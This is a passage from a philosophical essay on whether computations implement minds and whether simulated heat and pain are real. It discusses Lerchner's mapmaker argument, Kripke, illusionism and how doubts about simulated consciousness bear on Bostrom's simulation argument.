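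The definition may also be too strict, which matters more for simulations. A simulated neuron whose value moves around in virtual memory has no region of its own. Chalmers suggests a definition in two stages. The computer implements a large automaton made of memory cells and addresses, and a mathematical relation connects that automaton to the simulated brain. This seems workable, but the second stage needs rules about which relations count, because Putnam's key was a mathematical relation too. Chalmers doesn't give these rules. Kanai and Ma's requirement that the states be the machine's own is one attempt at such a rule.

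Even with good rules, one machine may run several automata at once. Chalmers accepts this and says that a powerful computer running two AI programs might have two minds. The philosopher Oron Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow a single system to implement several complex automata, and so perhaps to have several minds. He thinks such cases count against the idea that the right computation is enough for a mind.

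Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, makes a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system goes through the *trace* of an automaton, meaning the series of states the automaton passes through on one run. This doesn't show that rocks compute. But if a person's experience now depends only on what actually happens, as many people feel when they hear about Maudlin's Olympia, then the right trace may be enough for experience, and rocks may have experiences too. A functionalist could reply that the two-bit machine does more than go through a series of states, because the voltage in one register sets the voltage in the other, and nothing in the rock works like that. This reply requires the right causes on the actual run, but not any abilities that the run leaves unused. It therefore depends on explaining what a cause is without mentioning what would have happened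 otherwise, which is difficult.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks no rule about mappings could help. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (March 2026), he argues that computation is always somebody's description of a physical process. He states that his conclusions don't necessarily reflect his employer's views.

He starts from a standard definition of implementation. Suppose that a machine goes from physical state p to p′ while a computation goes from A to A′. The machine's physical causes have to mirror the logic of the computation, so that

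f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′

The physical states are things like voltages, and Lerchner takes the abstract states to be concepts, such as red or pain. An animal forms the concept of red by seeing many red things and filtering out the differences between them. This takes energy and requires experiences of red. The mapping f assigns voltages to concepts, and it exists only in the mind of whoever makes the assignment. Lerchner calls this person the *mapmaker*, because "observer" sounds too passive.

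His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A machine computes only if someone assigns concepts to its physical states.
2. Only a conscious being has concepts to assign.
3. So there is no computation without a conscious being.
4. So consciousness can't be a product of computation.

Lerchner separates two processes to answer the objection that a chip has its 0s and 1s whatever anyone thinks. In *discretization*, which is ordinary physics, a circuit settles at a stable voltage, such as 5 volts, and resists small disturbances. In *alphabetization*, someone treats a whole range of voltages as one symbol, such as 1, from a finite set. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real change in the machine, but it may not affect the computation. Lerchner concludes that the computation follows the mapmaker's rules, not the physics.

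Seth ties consciousness to life, but Lerchner allows that engineers might build a conscious machine out of non-living material. Its physical make-up would make it conscious, which no program could do.

### Names and patterns

As one example, Lerchner points out that the hands of an analogue clock tell the time only because people have agreed what the angles mean, and that the clock is otherwise just moving metal. But the minute hand goes round twelve times for each turn of the hour hand whether or not anyone can tell the time, and functionalists need only facts of that kind.

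Suppose the builder of the two-bit machine calls a high voltage 1 and a low voltage 0, and a rival does the opposite. The builder says an XOR gate sets one of the registers, because the gate outputs 1 when its inputs differ. The rival says the same gate outputs 1 when its inputs are the same, which is a different operation. Nothing in the machine shows that either is wrong. But both agree that the output voltage is high when exactly one input voltage is high. If someone forces a register to a high voltage, the builder and the rival will also agree about every voltage that follows. Chalmers's conditions concern this pattern, and the states in his definition are only positions in it. Those states don't have to be anyone's concepts, so a functionalist can reject premise 1.

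The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini defines computation by the physical states that a mechanism's own organization distinguishes, without mentioning what they represent. Lerchner replies with the *melody paradox*, in which a device steps through a series of voltages. Depending on the key used to interpret them, the voltages could represent a tune, the same tune backwards, a stream of share prices or noise.

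The tune and the share prices may differ only in what people call the voltages, but the same voltages often can't represent the tune backwards. If the voltages are low, low, high and the tune is C, C, G, then the tune backwards is G, C, C. A low voltage would have to mean G the first time and C the second, but in Lerchner's formula f gives each state only one value. A tune that never repeats a note can be reversed. But a watch can imitate a device that only steps through a fixed series, so we learn little from such a device about machines whose parts affect one another.

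The noise is harder to dismiss, because it depends on how finely one divides the voltages. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend Lerchner on this point, though they think earlier writers anticipated most of his argument. They say that even if computation belongs to real mechanisms, as Piccinini thinks, someone still has to decide which states to distinguish and where the system ends. If two different machines run the same computation, that computation is an abstract type to which both belong, and Bishop and Nasuto think only a mapmaker can identify which systems belong to it.

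It takes a person to find out which systems belong, but they can belong even if nobody finds out, just as two stones can have the same mass even if nobody ever weighs them. Temperature is a closer comparison because an enormous number of arrangements of argon atoms have the same temperature. A small movement of one atom is a real event that may leave the temperature unchanged, just as the rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts can leave the stored bit unchanged. Physicists choose to describe gases this way, but temperature had effects before there were any physicists, such as when hot springs scalded animals.

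In a chip, the next gate groups the voltages. It responds the same way to 2.0 volts and 2.1 volts because engineers designed it to, and it would keep doing so if every engineer died. It is harder to say where the system ends and which level of detail matters, and Bishop and Nasuto are right that nobody has a satisfactory rule. But nobody has one for brains either, where it is just as unclear whether ion channels, neurons or whole regions are the parts that matter to experience.

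According to the online essay *Computation enables action*, Alex Bogdan criticizes premise 2 because Lerchner treats having a concept as if it already required consciousness, which "risks deciding the issue by definition". Lerchner partly anticipates this criticism by considering an algorithm that sorts data into clusters without human help. He says the algorithm might find what red things have in common, but without any experience of red it would have only a dense region in a space of numbers, not a concept. This clarifies what he means by "concept", but it doesn't show that computation needs concepts in that sense.

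*Computation enables action* also argues that the mapmaker must be a process in the brain, in which case software could perhaps carry out the same process. Lerchner denies that the brain contains a decoder. He says the mapmaker is the whole organism, whose metabolism filters a continuous environment into distinct states. But then some matter can divide things into states without anyone else interpreting it, and he needs to explain why only organisms or similar systems can do this. He could say that only they have the physical dynamics that consciousness requires, but then his case would depend on a theory of what consciousness requires, which he says he doesn't need.

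### Why a gate switches

Lerchner also argues from causes. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because something hurts, and it would do the same if the symbols stood for nothing. So what the symbols mean has no effects in a computer. A person's pain does have effects, since it can make them say "I am in pain", which moves air. Lerchner concludes that running a program can't produce pain.

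A neuron, too, fires because the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold, not because something hurts. If explaining a chip's behavior by its voltages shows that pain has no causal role in it, the same argument applies to the brain.

Lerchner answers that an experience is a physical state of the organism, so it has physical effects like any other physical state. He relies on the principle of *causal closure*, that physical events have physical causes. A functionalist can say the same about the chip. For the functionalist, the simulated woman's pain consists of voltages that affect one another in a certain pattern, so when those voltages make her simulated hand pull away, her pain is making it pull away. Either claim could be false, but the argument about voltages is no reason to prefer one over the other.

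The argument refutes the idea that a machine could feel pain because a programmer had named a variable "pain", but functionalists never thought the name mattered. Someone could rename the variable and the simulated woman would still pull her hand away.

Lerchner accepts that robots act. A sensor turns heat into a voltage and then a number, a program works on the number, and a motor turns the result into a force. He rejects the inference that the program therefore has experiences, which he calls the *transduction fallacy*. *Computation enables action* misses this point when it argues that robots that plan and then pick things up refute the claim that symbols can't affect the world. The essay also says that whether robots have an inner life is a separate question.

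Bishop and Nasuto describe a robot controlled by a culture of living rat neurons on a grid of electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's surroundings and sent back commands, but the system showed no evidence of agency or understanding. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that even living tissue has no meaning of its own when engineers merely plug it into a machine, and that meaning needs a whole organism with a stake in staying alive. But a dish of neurons isn't organized like a rat's brain, so functionalists would also expect it to show no agency or understanding.

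Lerchner also discusses Chalmers's story about replacing neurons with chips. He argues that the chips would copy a neuron's signals but leave out its metabolism, just as a mechanical heart pumps blood but doesn't release a living heart's hormones. The loss of experience would then be no mystery, because the surgeons would have removed what produces it. This is a fair warning about simple chips. But Chalmers asked what Joe, the patient, would experience with half of his neurons replaced, and Lerchner's answer covers only the end of the operation.

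### A fire with the screen switched off

The argon program takes no input once it is running, so a watch and a dial can imitate it. If only the sequence of its complete states matters, a watch with a long enough key contains a hot gas too. The difference is only in the parts. In the computer, changing the stored velocity of one atom changes the paths of its neighbours, but no part of the watch corresponds to an atom.

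Suppose the monitor is off and the program saves nothing, so nobody ever sees the output. The simulated cold block still warms up when it touches the hot one. Only the conversion to kelvins depends on a reader. Structuralists care about how the blocks affect each other, so for them a detailed enough simulated fire doesn't need an observer. On Lerchner's view, a machine that nobody interprets contains only changing voltages, not even a description of a fire.

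Cryptographers can run programs on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Suppose someone simulates the furnace this way and then destroys the key. The stored velocities look like random digits, and nobody can tell the hot block from the cold one. But the encrypted numbers affect one another as the velocities should. If someone copies one atom's encrypted velocity over another's, the simulated gas will respond correctly. Chalmers's conditions require that a suitable mapping exists, not that anybody knows it, so by those conditions the furnace is probably still there. Anyone who finds this absurd needs a stricter rule about mappings. That rule has to allow for virtual memory, or it will exclude ordinary simulations too.

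## Whether simulated heat is real if nobody feels it

The simulated cold block warms up even when the screen is off and the encryption key is gone, so heat in a simulation doesn't seem to need an outside observer. But perhaps it needs someone inside who can feel warm. In that case, a simulated world without conscious inhabitants would contain no heat, and we would have to determine whether simulated minds are real before we could say whether a simulated furnace produces real heat.

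### A fire before there were animals

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke (1980) imagines God creating the world. To create heat, God only has to set molecules moving fast enough. (Kripke uses "heat" in the everyday way, for the motion that makes a thing hot.) A fire then makes the earth hot even if nobody is there to see it. To make the fire *feel* hot, God must also create creatures in whom the motion causes a certain sensation, which Kripke calls S.

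People use the sensation S to pick out heat, but heat could exist without causing S. Kripke imagines a planet whose inhabitants don't get S from moving molecules but do get it from something else. They could call that other thing "heat", and it would feel to them just as heat feels to us, but it wouldn't be heat.

We pick out pain by how it feels, and unlike with heat, that feeling is what makes it pain. Philosophers often use C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, as a stand-in for whatever happens in the nervous system when something hurts. It seems that God could create a creature with active C-fibres and still have to settle whether it feels the activity as pain, a tickle, warmth or nothing. If it feels nothing, it has no pain, even though its C-fibres are active.

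Kripke used this contrast against the theory that pain simply is C-fibre activity. If two things are identical, neither can exist without the other, yet C-fibre activity without pain seems possible. Molecular motion without heat can also seem possible, but we can explain that mistake, because we are confusing it with molecular motion without the sensation of heat, which really is possible. The same explanation fails for pain, because C-fibre activity without the sensation of pain would just be C-fibre activity without pain. Kripke admits that this doesn't prove the theory false, since its defenders may find another explanation.

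The argument about simulated worlds requires only the weaker claim that a pain nobody feels is not a pain. Someone who thinks pain is C-fibre activity can accept this and add that C-fibre activity is always felt.

Even the modest part conflicts somewhat with ordinary speech. People say that a headache lasted all afternoon, although they forgot it during a film. Perhaps they went on feeling it without paying attention, or perhaps it stopped and came back. Someone who insists that the headache was there but completely unfelt is using "headache" to mean the cause of the feeling, while the discussion below is about the feeling itself.

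The word *heat* is also used in two ways. *Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument* attacks Kripke's contrast partly on the ground that philosophers use the terms in these identity claims ambiguously, sometimes defining heat as a subjective experience. That complaint about wording is fair. If "heat" means the sensation of heat, then unfelt heat is as impossible as unfelt pain. But the motion of a fire's molecules is still distinct from the warmth somebody feels, and only the motion can exist when nobody feels anything.

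### Virtually hot, but not virtually in pain

An engineer outside the simulation says that a simulated stove isn't hot, and a woman who lives in the simulation says that it is. Both can be right if each uses "hot" for a property of stoves in their own world. They can't settle a disagreement about the woman's pain this way. If touching the stove hurts her, the engineer is wrong to say that there is no pain in the computer, and if it doesn't, her scream isn't a sign of pain, whatever standard people in her world use.

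The word "virtual" also works differently in the two cases. On the view that Declos discusses, calling a tomato "virtually red" only specifies which kind of redness it has. Calling the woman "virtually in pain" says no more than "in pain" if she feels it. If she feels nothing, it means that she isn't in pain, although something in her has the usual causes and effects of pain.

A simulated person's pain might not feel exactly like ours. Her burn might throb where ours stings, and we might have no word for that feeling. But it would still hurt, and that is enough to make it pain in both her sense of the word and ours.

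One could try to treat pain as realizer functionalism treats heat, so that "pain" refers to whatever state plays the pain role in us. Kripke rejects a closely related view because he finds one of its consequences absurd. If a brain state is a pain only because of its causes and effects, then the pain you have now could have existed without being a mental state at all, had the same brain state been connected differently.

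Chalmers, in *Finding Space in a Nonspatial World*, sets out a pattern of reasoning, familiar from the work of Frank Jackson and David Lewis, that shows where heat and pain separate. Applied to the simulated stove, it would run like this:

1. Heat is whatever plays the heat role.
2. Given all the facts about the program and its states, a certain digital quantity plays the heat role.
3. Given the same facts, that quantity passes from the stove to the pan.
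4. So, given those facts, heat passes from the stove to the pan.

The parallel argument about the woman would assume that pain is whatever plays the pain role. Chalmers rejects this because he can conceive of something playing the whole role without pain, and perhaps of pain without the role. Someone who knew everything about the program could therefore work out where its heat goes but not whether anyone is in pain.

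### If there are no pure feels

*Illusionism* is the view that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. Illusionists accept that brains react to burns in complicated ways and that people describe some of those reactions as private, indescribable feelings. They deny that there is a further fact about feeling for people to describe. If they are right, we need to reconsider the contrast between heat and pain.

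The illusionist in *Phenomenal Consciousness*, a written debate, holds that people have experiences and emotions in the everyday sense, but that when they talk about what an experience is like, they are tracking complex patterns of reaction that they mistake for pure feels. The illusionist compares this account to a psychological explanation of why people believe in ghosts. Schwarz (2019), in *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, similarly thinks that the way the brain processes sensory information makes some of its states seem to have special properties that nothing physical could determine. He considers this appearance an illusion, but thinks people are still right when they judge that someone feels pain.

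Kripke's followers will object to the ghost comparison. A house can seem haunted without being haunted, but Kripke says that anyone to whom things seem exactly as they would if they were in pain is in pain. An illusionist has to reply that "seeming to hurt" means being disposed to judge and react in certain ways, which doesn't require a pure feel. Neither side can refute the other without assuming the point in dispute. Chalmers can give up the idea that objects are in space as space appears to us, but he treats his own phenomenal consciousness as more or less non-negotiable. To an illusionist, his confidence that he is conscious is one of the things a theory of the brain should explain.

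Illusionism makes pain more like heat. If "pain" refers to a pattern of reaction, then a simulated woman with the same pattern is in pain in our sense. If it refers to the particular biological process that produces the pattern in us, she has only a counterpart of pain, just as her stove has only a counterpart of our heat. On this second reading, she could say she is "in pain", a host engineer could say she is not, and both could be right. Kripke's contrast between pain and heat was supposed to rule this out. No hidden fact would decide between the two readings.

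Illusionism gives no special reason to dismiss simulated people. It denies that *anyone's* pain has a pure feel, yet an illusionist who burns a hand still has good reason to cool the burn. If a pattern of reactions makes a human's burn bad, an illusionist who thinks the same pattern doesn't matter in a simulation has to explain why the material matters.

### Whether heat has to feel warm

For Kripke, sensation helps us identify heat but is not part of what heat is. By contrast, *phenomenal functionalism*, as Ney defines it in *On Phenomenal Functionalism about the Properties of Virtual and Non-virtual Objects*, holds that whether a thing has a given property is determined by the kind of sensory experience such things typically cause in normal perceivers in normal viewing conditions. Applied to heat, this would mean that a stove is hot because stoves in that state typically make normal people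 feel heat.

Ney challenges both the view and Chalmers's use of it to defend virtual reality. Her worry about shape is that geometry, not appearance, makes a thing round, and a similar worry applies to heat. Skin can distinguish a cool bath from a warm one, but not a furnace at 1,200 K from one at 1,500 K, because both burn it. The second furnace is still hotter, and heat will flow from it to the first. Nobody has ever felt the centre of the Sun, which is at about 15 million kelvins, and no conditions for feeling it would count as normal.

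Sensations can also fail to match temperature in ordinary life. Menthol makes a mouth feel cool without cooling it much, and chilli makes it feel hot. A phenomenal functionalist can say that these aren't normal conditions. But the obvious way to define normal conditions is as those in which warm objects feel warm, and that uses the temperature of objects to explain what temperature is.

Chalmers replies that Ney attributes to him a simpler view than his own. On the simpler view, which he thinks is implausible, a spatial property such as squareness is just whatever causes experiences of squareness. His 2012 book *Constructing the World* discussed several versions without choosing one. He now leans towards a combined version, in which space is whatever plays a role that includes causing spatial experiences and governing how things move and interact. He answers Ney and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel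 directly in *The Virtual as the Digital*, with particular attention to how space and consciousness are connected.

On a combined account, the list of what heat does also includes making people feel warm. This effect could help people identify heat, which might then exist where nobody feels anything, or it could be a condition that heat has to meet wherever it occurs.

Chalmers is also interested in a version for space that leaves out experience, partly because some physicists hope to derive space from something more basic without bringing conscious minds into the derivation. In his paper on nonspatial worlds, he says that a theory of space that mentions experience depends on a theory of the mind. He suggests defining distance partly by how it limits interaction, since things generally affect nearby objects more than distant ones.

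Defining a property by a role that doesn't mention experience wouldn't work well for colour, because, as Chalmers notes, colours do little of interest in the physical world apart from affecting perceivers. Heat looks more like space than like colour, because it drives winds, melts rock and boils water whether or not anyone notices. In one respect, heat is easier to define this way than space. Peacocke's example of pitch was meant to show that motion and interaction aren't enough to make something a dimension of space, and it is hard to say exactly what else is needed. Physicists can specify temperature's role precisely, without mentioning experience, using the relation between a system's energy and the number of its possible arrangements.

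So there may be two concepts of heat. Chalmers distinguishes the prescientific concepts of space and mass from those of theoretical physics, and thinks experience helps define only the prescientific ones. Both concepts of mass can still pick out the same property, because the thing that feels heavy is also the thing that resists acceleration. Likewise, a cook who identifies hot pans by touch and a physicist who never touches one can be talking about the same property.

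### Four cases

Take a simulated world that contains everything on the physical part of the list, including stoves, ice and thermometers. Its inhabitants are either conscious or not. The heat role either leaves sensation out or requires something in that world to feel warm. By the standards of the simulated world, the results are:

| | Conscious inhabitants, who feel warmth | Unconscious inhabitants |
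|---|---|---|
| Role without sensation | heat | heat |
| Role that requires sensation | heat | no heat |

If heat is defined without reference to sensation, the simulated stove counts as hot whether or not the inhabitants are conscious, because it melts simulated ice and raises the reading on a simulated thermometer. If the definition also requires that the stove make somebody feel warm, it counts as hot only if the inhabitants are conscious.

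A role for heat can mention sensation without ruling out heat in a world where nobody feels anything. Chalmers discusses a *zombie* world, which is physically just like ours but has no consciousness. Nothing there causes spatial experiences, yet he says the world still contains space, because something plays the rest of the role and a thing can deserve the name without playing all of it. If the same is true of heat, the zombie world has heat even on the combined account. It would lack heat only if heat had to cause warm sensations.

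The view that heat requires somebody to feel it has an awkward result outside simulations too. The early universe was full of gas at thousands of kelvins but had no animals, so on this view the gas wasn't hot then. One could count creatures that lived billions of years later, but then a stove in the simulation might be hot today because of a mind that the program will produce in the future.

A weaker version requires only that the stove *would* cause warm sensations in a normal perceiver, if one were there. This allows the early universe to have been hot before anyone could feel it. Whether it allows heat in the unconscious simulation depends on who counts as a possible perceiver. If no simulated brain could be conscious, the woman in the kitchen doesn't qualify, however she is organized. But an engineer could connect a biological brain to the simulation and convert the simulated stove's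 temperature into signals in the nerves that sense warmth. If that counts, a stove that nobody has ever felt is hot partly because somebody could build such a connection. It seems simpler to leave sensation out of the requirement.

Kripke's planet suggests the same choice. Suppose that simulated people are conscious but their nerves make ice feel warm and stoves feel cold. On simple phenomenal functionalism, their ice is hot, although it freezes whatever touches it. On a combined account, one property melts things and another causes the sensation of heat, so neither plays the whole role. On an account that leaves out sensation, their stoves are hot and their nerves are unusual, which would be the most useful description for practical tasks such as cooking.

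A combined account also faces a converse problem. A game furnace might give a player convincing sensations of warmth but never pass energy to anything else in the game. If causing the sensation is enough to make the furnace hot, then a world with the same hardware but no conscious players has no hot furnace. The apparently physical statement "the furnace is hot" would then imply that somebody is conscious. Chalmers notes a similar problem for his account of space, and says it isn't obvious whether some combined version can avoid it.

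### A hot shower

A person's feeling of warmth can also differ from their actual temperature. In a footnote to his criticism of the simulation hypothesis, Godfrey-Smith names a hot shower and a skateboard crash as experiences that might be hard to produce in virtual reality. Chalmers applies this to biosims, whose brains are outside the simulation. He asks whether the engineers must actually heat and shake a biosim's brain, or whether the brain can have these experiences just by representing heat and movement.

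Representing warmth seems to be enough to produce the basic sensation. Warm water affects nerve endings in the skin, and the brain receives their electrical signals rather than the water's heat. People with a rising fever often shiver and feel cold even though their bodies are hotter than usual. If the biosim's engineers send the right signals, the subject should feel hot water on their back while their brain stays at 37 °C.

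A long hot shower does more than send signals, though. It can warm the blood, and the blood can warm the brain. Suppose that some process in a neuron runs two and a half times as fast for every 10 °C. Warming it by half a degree speeds it up by

2.5^(0.5/10) ≈ 1.05

or about 5 percent. That might contribute to the drowsiness people feel afterwards, and it wouldn't arrive as a message from the skin. The crash makes this clearer, because a blow to the head can knock someone out by shaking the brain itself. Chalmers suspects that an advanced biosimulator could deal with such cases in several ways. The engineers might heat the blood going to the brain, or leave it alone and use drugs or electrodes to produce the same changes.

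If they use a heater, the heat that reaches the brain is ordinary heat from the host's world. The simulated water never warmed anything outside the simulation. At most, its stored temperature controlled the heater, as the simulated gas controlled the engineer's hotplate.

Chalmers says that a pure simulation just has to include a warm brain in a hot shower. Simulated water warms simulated skin and blood, and if warmth speeds up neurons, the program makes the simulated neurons run 5 percent faster by the simulated clock. A wholly simulated bather doesn't need a heater, and the chip can stay cool. Whether we call the simulated brain "really" warm changes neither this calculation nor the bather's contented reaction.

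Whether anyone feels the warmth of the simulated shower is a separate question. A functionalist expects the bather to feel it if the simulated brain has the right organization, including whatever effects warmth has on neurons. Godfrey-Smith doubts it because he thinks experience may depend on electrical oscillations that the computer only represents. His doubt isn't about the brain's temperature, and putting the computer in a warm room wouldn't supply the oscillations.

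### Who gets burned

If the people in a simulated town are conscious, they feel burns when a programmer sets fire to it, whether or not the simulated fire is really hot. She can't justify doing it for fun on the grounds that the fire is only a representation, with no more heat than a fire in a novel. Pain doesn't require heat, since stimulating the right nerves can cause a biosim in a headset game real agony without any fire.

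She might also be a realist about simulated heat and worry about the same fire for the wrong reason, which is that its heat is real. If the town's inhabitants are unconscious, the flames may be really hot by the town's standards and still hurt no one. Some people think that frustrating an unconscious being's goals can harm it. On that view the fire might still be wrong, but because the inhabitants have goals rather than because the flames are hot.

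The heat could still matter indirectly. If only living things can be conscious, and living requires real energy to pass through a body, then someone who denies that simulated energy is energy has a reason to deny that the townspeople feel anything. Even then, the fire would be harmless because the townspeople felt nothing.

Godfrey-Smith says that if someone is simulating us for recreation, and people in our world experience roughly what they appear to, then the recreation is rather sadistic. He notes that some versions of the simulation hypothesis face a problem of evil, like the one religious believers face when they ask why a good God permits suffering. The simulators couldn't excuse the suffering on the grounds that simulated heat doesn't warm the computer room.

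## What the simulation hypothesis loses if simulated beings cannot be conscious

The best-known argument that we may live in a simulation depends on simulated people being conscious, but not on simulated stoves being hot. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) argues from the number of people who have experiences like ours. Simulated people who feel nothing don't add to that number, whether or not the fires around them are hot.

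Bostrom even expects simulators to simplify the physics. They could leave out the fine structure of the Earth's interior, and fill in microscopic details elsewhere only when somebody is about to look. A kettle in such a world might consist of one stored temperature and some rules about boiling, with no molecules until someone examines it closely. That makes it more like the furnace in a video game than like the box of argon. But Bostrom thinks the simulators would have to simulate brains down to the neurons or further, and that this would take most of the computation.

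### Counting the people

An *ancestor simulation* covers the whole mental history of a people like the simulators' own forebears. Bostrom (2009), in *The Simulation Argument*, claims that at least one of these is true:

1. Nearly every civilization that gets as far as ours dies out before its technology matures.
2. Nearly every civilization whose technology does mature stops wanting to run ancestor simulations.
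3. Nearly everyone whose experiences are like ours is simulated.

The reasoning is mostly arithmetic. Let p be the share of civilizations that reach the necessary technology, N the average number of ancestor simulations that those civilizations run, and H the average number of people who live in a civilization before that stage. For each civilization there are then H unsimulated people and pNH simulated ones, so the fraction of people who are simulated is

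f = pNH / (pNH + H) = pN / (pN + 1)

H cancels because each simulation contains as many people as a real history. If one civilization in a hundred gets that far, and those civilizations run an average of 100,000 simulations each, pN is 1,000 and f is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999.

Bostrom expects N to be enormous unless hardly anyone wants to run simulations. He estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and that simulating all of human history would take up to 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a planet might perform 10⁴² operations per second, so it could simulate that history in a millionth of a second.

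Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to get from f to a conclusion about you. Suppose 30 percent of people carry a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If you have never been tested, you should be 30 percent confident that you carry it, even though carriers lead different lives. In the same way, if 99.9 percent of people with human experiences are simulated, and nothing in your experience shows whether you are one of them, you should be 99.9 percent confident that you are.

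Bostrom's 2003 abstract gives the third alternative as "we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation". In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers points out that this doesn't strictly follow. Suppose a coin toss decided whether anyone would ever run simulations, and you haven't seen the result. Then either nobody runs them or most people are simulated, but you should be only about half confident that you are simulated.

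Chalmers also doubts whether simulated people would outnumber unsimulated ones. Some simulations may cover only one town, and a civilization might build more robots with human experiences, outside any simulation, than simulated people. Aaronson, in *On whether we're living in a simulation*, notes that a simulating computer has to fit inside its own universe, so simulated universes should be smaller than their hosts. If somebody is simulating us, they presumably live in a universe bigger than the one we see, and they aren't our descendants. These problems would remain even if everyone agreed that simulated people are conscious.

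### Where consciousness comes in

Bostrom assumes *substrate independence*, noting briefly that it isn't entirely uncontroversial. He needs only a fairly modest version of it, on which copying the brain's computational processes in fine enough detail, perhaps synapse by synapse, would produce experience. This doesn't have to be a necessary truth, and behaving like a human being doesn't have to be enough for consciousness. Birch, in *On the simulation argument and selective skepticism*, also finds this assumption in Bostrom's premise about what future computers could do.

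The assumption is easy to miss in the formula because it is hidden in H, which counts people with experiences. If c is the share of simulated people who are conscious, then

f = cpN / (cpN + 1)

Bostrom's formula is the case where c is 1. If c is 0, f is also 0, however many simulations anyone runs.

The share of simulated people who are conscious could also be small but not zero, even if functionalism is true. Bostrom (2025) suggests in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that simulators might model a few interesting people in full and fill the rest of the world with extras who have no experiences. If only one simulated person in a thousand were conscious and pN were 1,000, you would be as likely to be unsimulated as simulated.

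If no simulated person can be conscious, a short argument shows that we aren't pure sims. No pure sim is conscious, you are conscious, and so you are not a pure sim. An unconscious sim could print the same argument, of course, and be wrong about the second premise. So the argument can't convince an onlooker who has only your words to go on. But if you have a headache while you read it, you have evidence that the sim lacks. (An illusionist won't accept that there is any such extra evidence.)

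To rule out pure simulation, the other premise has to cover every possible simulation in every possible host, and an experiment on human volunteers can't show that by itself. One reader of the online post *We are not living in a simulation* objected in a comment that everything we know about brains and experience comes from observing this universe. If this universe is a simulation, the host's physics may be quite different. Even if neuroscientists showed that no computer *we* could build would ever feel anything, the hosts' computers might still contain whatever ours lack.

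### A computer that simulates a galaxy

Substrate independence alone isn't quite enough for Bostrom's argument. Beisbart grants that anything with the right structure is conscious, but asks whether a computer gets that structure by simulating a brain. He allows that the simulation tracks the brain accurately and in great detail. But tracking, as he defines it, concerns only the order of the machine's overall states. The machine's parts don't have to interact as neurons do, and on an ordinary computer they don't. The computer calculates a simulated neuron's new value from a few registers and the stored program, and nothing in a brain corresponds to the program.

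He supports this with a dilemma. An engineer who looked only at the hardware would see nothing in common among the computer's states that correspond to conscious states of the brain. Grouping them together would be artificial, like the philosopher Nelson Goodman's category "grue", which covers things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. It would be odd if such a grouping made the difference between feeling and not feeling. But if only the natural properties of the hardware matter, then a computer that simulates a brain and one that simulates a galaxy are either both conscious or both not, and the argument gets no support from the fact that one of them simulates a brain.

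A functionalist can reply that changing one stored value affects the others differently in the two machines. Whether that difference is natural enough to matter is the same dispute about mappings as before, and Beisbart doesn't claim to have proved his side.

He makes an exception for special hardware whose electronic parts are connected the way neurons are, and integrated information theory allows something similar. This exception could save Bostrom's argument. Suppose each ancestor simulation took a billion times the resources on this hardware. A planet's worth of computing that could otherwise produce a history every millionth of a second would then need about 17 minutes for each. It would still produce more than 30,000 histories a year. The argument can therefore hold even if conscious simulations need far more resources, but not if they are impossible.

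### What to do with a 50 percent chance

Hardly anyone should be certain whether simulated people can be conscious. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that they can be, and you are sure that pN is 1,000. Then 99.9 percent of people with experiences like yours are simulated if simulated people can be conscious, and none are if they can't be.

One rule is to average these two fractions, weighting each by how likely you think it is:

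0.5 × 0.999 + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 0.50

In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers says that your confidence that you are a sim should equal the expected fraction of beings with experiences like yours who are sims. If you still think there is a 50 percent chance that simulated people can be conscious after taking your own existence into account, your confidence should be 50 percent.

A rival rule, the *self-indication assumption*, says that your own existence should change your mind about that. It treats the fact that you exist as evidence for hypotheses on which there are more people in your position. For every unsimulated person, there are 1,001 conscious people if simulated people can be conscious, and only one if they can't. So the rule multiplies the odds in favour of conscious simulations by 1,001, and the probability that you are simulated becomes

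(0.5 × 1,000) / (0.5 × 1,001 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.998

The rules come further apart as doubts about simulated consciousness grow. With pN still at 1,000, the probability that you are simulated is:

| Credence that simulated people can be conscious | Averaging | Favouring more observers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.998 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.990 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.909 |

If you average, you can never be more confident that you are a pure sim than that pure sims can be conscious, so what biologists and philosophers say about simulated brains bears directly on the answer. Their views hardly matter if you instead favour hypotheses with more observers. Someone who is 99 percent sure that simulated people feel nothing should then still be 91 percent sure that they are simulated, and a larger pN would outweigh even stronger doubts.

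The observer-favouring rule works well when a chance event is repeated many times. Suppose a coin toss decides whether one person or 1,001 people will wake up in identical rooms. If experimenters repeat this many times, nearly everyone who wakes up does so after a toss that produced 1,001 people, and nearly everyone who bets on that result wins. But whether simulations can be conscious isn't decided by repeated tosses. The question presumably has one answer, which is the same for every civilization. It also seems too easy that the rule would raise your confidence that simulated brains can be conscious from 50 percent to 99.9 percent without your having looked at a brain.

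One can also adopt this rule by accident. Beisbart restates Bostrom's argument by multiplying the number of simulated people by the chances that civilizations survive and run simulations, then comparing the result with the number of unsimulated people. That is reasonable for survival, because roughly the expected share of a large group of civilizations will survive. But multiplying 1,000 sims by a 50 percent chance of consciousness gives 500 conscious sims, when there are really either 1,000 or none. The answer is then 500/501, or 0.998 again.

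### If only the simulated are conscious

In the draft paper *Zombies in the Basement?*, Barta (2024) considers the reverse possibility, that silicon can support consciousness and carbon can't. Our being conscious would then prove that we were silicon simulations of carbon-based brains, even though we believed we were the originals. The beings who built the simulation would not be conscious.

Barta doesn't think this is likely. He argues that we don't know what underlies our own experience, so anyone who takes seriously the idea that only unsimulated brains are conscious should take the reverse seriously too. He concludes that the two possibilities cancel out, and that consciousness is no evidence either way about whether we live in a simulation.

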